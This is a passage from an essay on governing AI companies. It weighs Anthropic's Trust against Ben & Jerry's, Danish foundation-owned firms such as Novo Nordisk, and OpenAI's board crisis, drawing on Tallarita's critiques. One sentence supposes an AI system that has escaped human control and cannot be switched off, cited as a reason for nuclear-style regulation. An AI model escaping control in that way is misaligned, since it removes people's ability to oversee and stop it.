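Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where self-appointing guardians of a mission could override investors. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's "social mission".

In July 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They thought selling in territories that Israel controls was inconsistent with the mission. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed. In 2022 Unilever responded by giving the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, including in those territories.

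Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Altman returned, and Sutskever and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians may do too much as well as too little, harming both investors and the mission.

Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and one of them, Anthropic, has had no public conflict yet. The harm to Unilever is also hard to separate from its other problems. Fried and Reiter mention billions in lost market value and the chief executive's resignation, but investors were also angry about Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for a consumer healthcare business.

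Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and could make a deal that bypassed the subsidiary's directors. Anthropic's design reduces this danger. Anthropic has no parent company, and the Trust chooses a majority of Anthropic's directors, so managers would find it much harder to transfer a model or a business against those directors' wishes.

### The Danish foundations

Northern Europe provides much more evidence, from less dramatic cases. Foundations control more than a thousand Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic. These "industrial foundations" have no owners. Their board members cannot take the profits for themselves, and they usually choose their own successors. Economists might expect such companies to perform poorly, because nobody at the top gets rich from their success.

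In a 1996 study of the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, tested the expectation that companies are less profitable when their owners have no personal profit motive. He found that foundation-controlled companies did no worse than those with family owners or many small stockholders. In 2004 Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those controlled by foundations performed at least as well as the others on risk-adjusted stock returns, accounting profits and market value.

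In 2018 Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn compared the time horizons of foundation-owned Danish companies with those of companies under other owners. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Advocates of foundation ownership commonly cite a Danish survival rate of about 60% after 40 years, compared with about 10% for other companies.

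That gap surely overstates what foundations achieve. Founders usually hand over a company that has already succeeded. J.C. Jacobsen, for example, started Carlsberg in 1847 and created its foundation 29 years later. Most companies that fail do so long before anyone would think of giving them to a foundation, so a comparison with ordinary companies partly measures which businesses founders choose to preserve. This problem affects the results on returns less, because they compare established companies with one another. Even so, foundation-owned companies may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

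Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School and Thomsen followed just over a hundred foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 to find out why some foundations do better than others. They measured the "managerial distance" between each foundation and its company, which is greater, for example, when the two boards share fewer members. Companies more distant from their foundations tended to perform better. Hansmann and Thomsen suggested that people outside a company's daily business judge its managers more as an owner would.

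On that measure, Anthropic's arrangement, with no trustee on the board, looks better than OpenAI's. But the study measured economic performance, and the separation that helps people judge profits may leave them knowing too little to judge a technical risk.

### What Novo Nordisk's foundation used its power for

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's stock, but shares with extra voting rights give it more than three quarters of the votes. It used that power openly in 2025, when the company was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in obesity drugs. Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive that year. In October the chair and six other directors said they would leave after failing to agree with the Foundation on how much of the board to replace, and in November stockholders elected the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the board.

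The episode shows that people who own none of the stock personally can act decisively against a board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the board and prevailed, whereas OpenAI's directors lost after dismissing one person. The foundation was helped by its majority of the votes and by a new chair who had run the company for 16 years.

The foundation's aim was commercial, however. It wanted the company to sell more drugs, and Sørensen said the old board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market. Staff and investors had far less reason to fight the foundation than Anthropic's staff and investors would have to fight trustees who wanted to delay a product.

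The Danish studies have the same limit. They measure profits, survival, borrowing and manager turnover, but none tests whether foundation-owned companies hold back a profitable product because it might hurt people who never bought it. A company could survive for a century while doing a good deal of harm. The studies support the claim that Anthropic can remain a competent business under directors chosen by people with no financial stake in it, but they don't show that it will be a safer one.

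Anthropic also lacks two features that help make the Danish model stable. A Danish foundation typically owns a large part of its company and pays for its charitable work from the dividends, so the foundation itself has money and a reason to keep the company healthy, while the Trust's share pays nothing. A Danish government authority also supervises industrial foundations and can remove board members who neglect their duties. No public body is known to have that role for the Trust.

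OpenAI's Foundation is closer to the Danish pattern on both points. Its 26% stake could fund an enormous amount of charity, but also gives it a reason to want a higher share price.

### Tallarita's argument

Tallarita doubts that any of these designs can keep a company safe when a lot of money is at stake. He first made this argument in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita 2023), published in the *Harvard Business Review* weeks after the OpenAI crisis.

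The argument is that an AI company needs huge sums of money from investors, who want profits. Lawyers could in theory write rules that fully prevent a company from putting profit first, but the company would then struggle to raise money against rivals with vaguer promises. Companies therefore adopt looser rules, which investors and staff push to loosen further. If the rules hold anyway, staff can take their knowledge to a company that doesn't have such rules.

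Tallarita also raises a problem that no choice of directors can solve. Corporate law deals with surprises by giving somebody the final say over the company's assets, but that right is useless if an AI system has escaped human control and can't be switched off. He therefore wants governments to regulate AI somewhat as they regulate nuclear materials. He accepts, though, that good corporate governance "can help in the transitional phase" (quoted in Board Agenda, 2023).

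By March 2024, Tallarita had a second objection, this time to companies that protect their boards from investors. He named Anthropic's Trust among these experiments and asked who would make sure that a protected board kept to its mission (Tallarita 2024). No contract can say in advance when to dismiss a chief executive or how to weigh safety against sales, so directors must have discretion. Because outsiders cannot observe the directors' characters, they need information about the company, and some of them need both the power and a strong incentive to enforce its promises.

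In an interview that was not about AI (Siegenthaler 2026, *Faculty Features*), Tallarita argued more generally that a legal duty means something only if someone else has a right to enforce it. Tallarita added that a law that merely permits managers to do good depends on whether they want to do so.

Anthropic's result on this test is mixed. The listing has made the company far more transparent, and its directors answer to trustees who have a mission and can remove them. But the trustees gain nothing personally by using that power well, and few outsiders can sue them. Under the Trust, protecting the mission still depends on good character, but on that of the trustees rather than the directors.

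Tallarita returned to the subject in a podcast about the S-1 on 10 November 2026, nine days before Anthropic's stock began trading. Frazier (2026), who interviewed him, listed their topics in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. They included the trustees without a financial interest, the unusual classes of stock, and what would make safety precautions last when they conflict sharply with profit.

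Tallarita, who has researched unequal voting rights, told Siegenthaler that about two thirds of companies with such rights choose the same or a similar degree of inequality, partly because lawyers warn founders against departing from the norm. Anthropic departed from it by giving its founders a fixed 50.1% and letting a separate trust choose most of the board. Investors and courts have little experience with that combination, so past cases are a poor guide to how it will work.

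Another law professor, Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley, made a similar point after the filing, arguing that "Anthropic's mission needs machinery" (Gadinis 2026).

### What a defender of the Trust can say

A defender of the Trust can accept that governments should regulate dangerous AI and still want the Trust until they do. Morley and colleagues, who helped design it, called it "a kind of modest experiment", not a substitute for law. Somebody has to choose Anthropic's directors in the meantime, and without the Trust, the founders could use their special share to choose all seven.

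The Danish record also weakens the claim that a mission needs outsiders with a strong financial incentive to enforce it. Foundation boards have overseen companies competently for generations with little personal reward, apparently out of professional pride, concern for their reputations and loyalty to a founder's wishes. Trustees such as Ben Bernanke have reputations to protect as well. Public enforcers can also be more active than Tallarita expected. In 2025, two attorneys general won conditions from OpenAI, a year after he described such officials as too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. The point about public enforcement supports OpenAI's structure more than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's Trust has no known public supervisor.

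Tallarita worries that guardians will not enforce the mission, but Fried and Reiter worry that nobody can restrain the guardians, so they welcomed the investors' power to end the Trust. Their argument, written in May, is weaker if the listing moved much of that power to the founders and employees.

The reply works best for decisions short of a crisis, such as whether to wait a month for more tests or whom to appoint when a seat opens. Directors who do not owe their seats to investors can sway such decisions without anyone threatening to resign. Tallarita himself recommended appointing people whose backgrounds differ from those of the managers, and rewarding the ones who put in the time. Narasimhan's background is different, but running Novartis leaves him less time for the board.

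The case for relying on a trustee's good judgment is much less convincing in a confrontation, because good judgment does nothing to stop employees from leaving or a supplier from hiring them. Those pressures defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's directors would have a better chance if they had agreed beforehand on what evidence would justify stopping a model, told the staff, and had a successor ready who could keep the company running.
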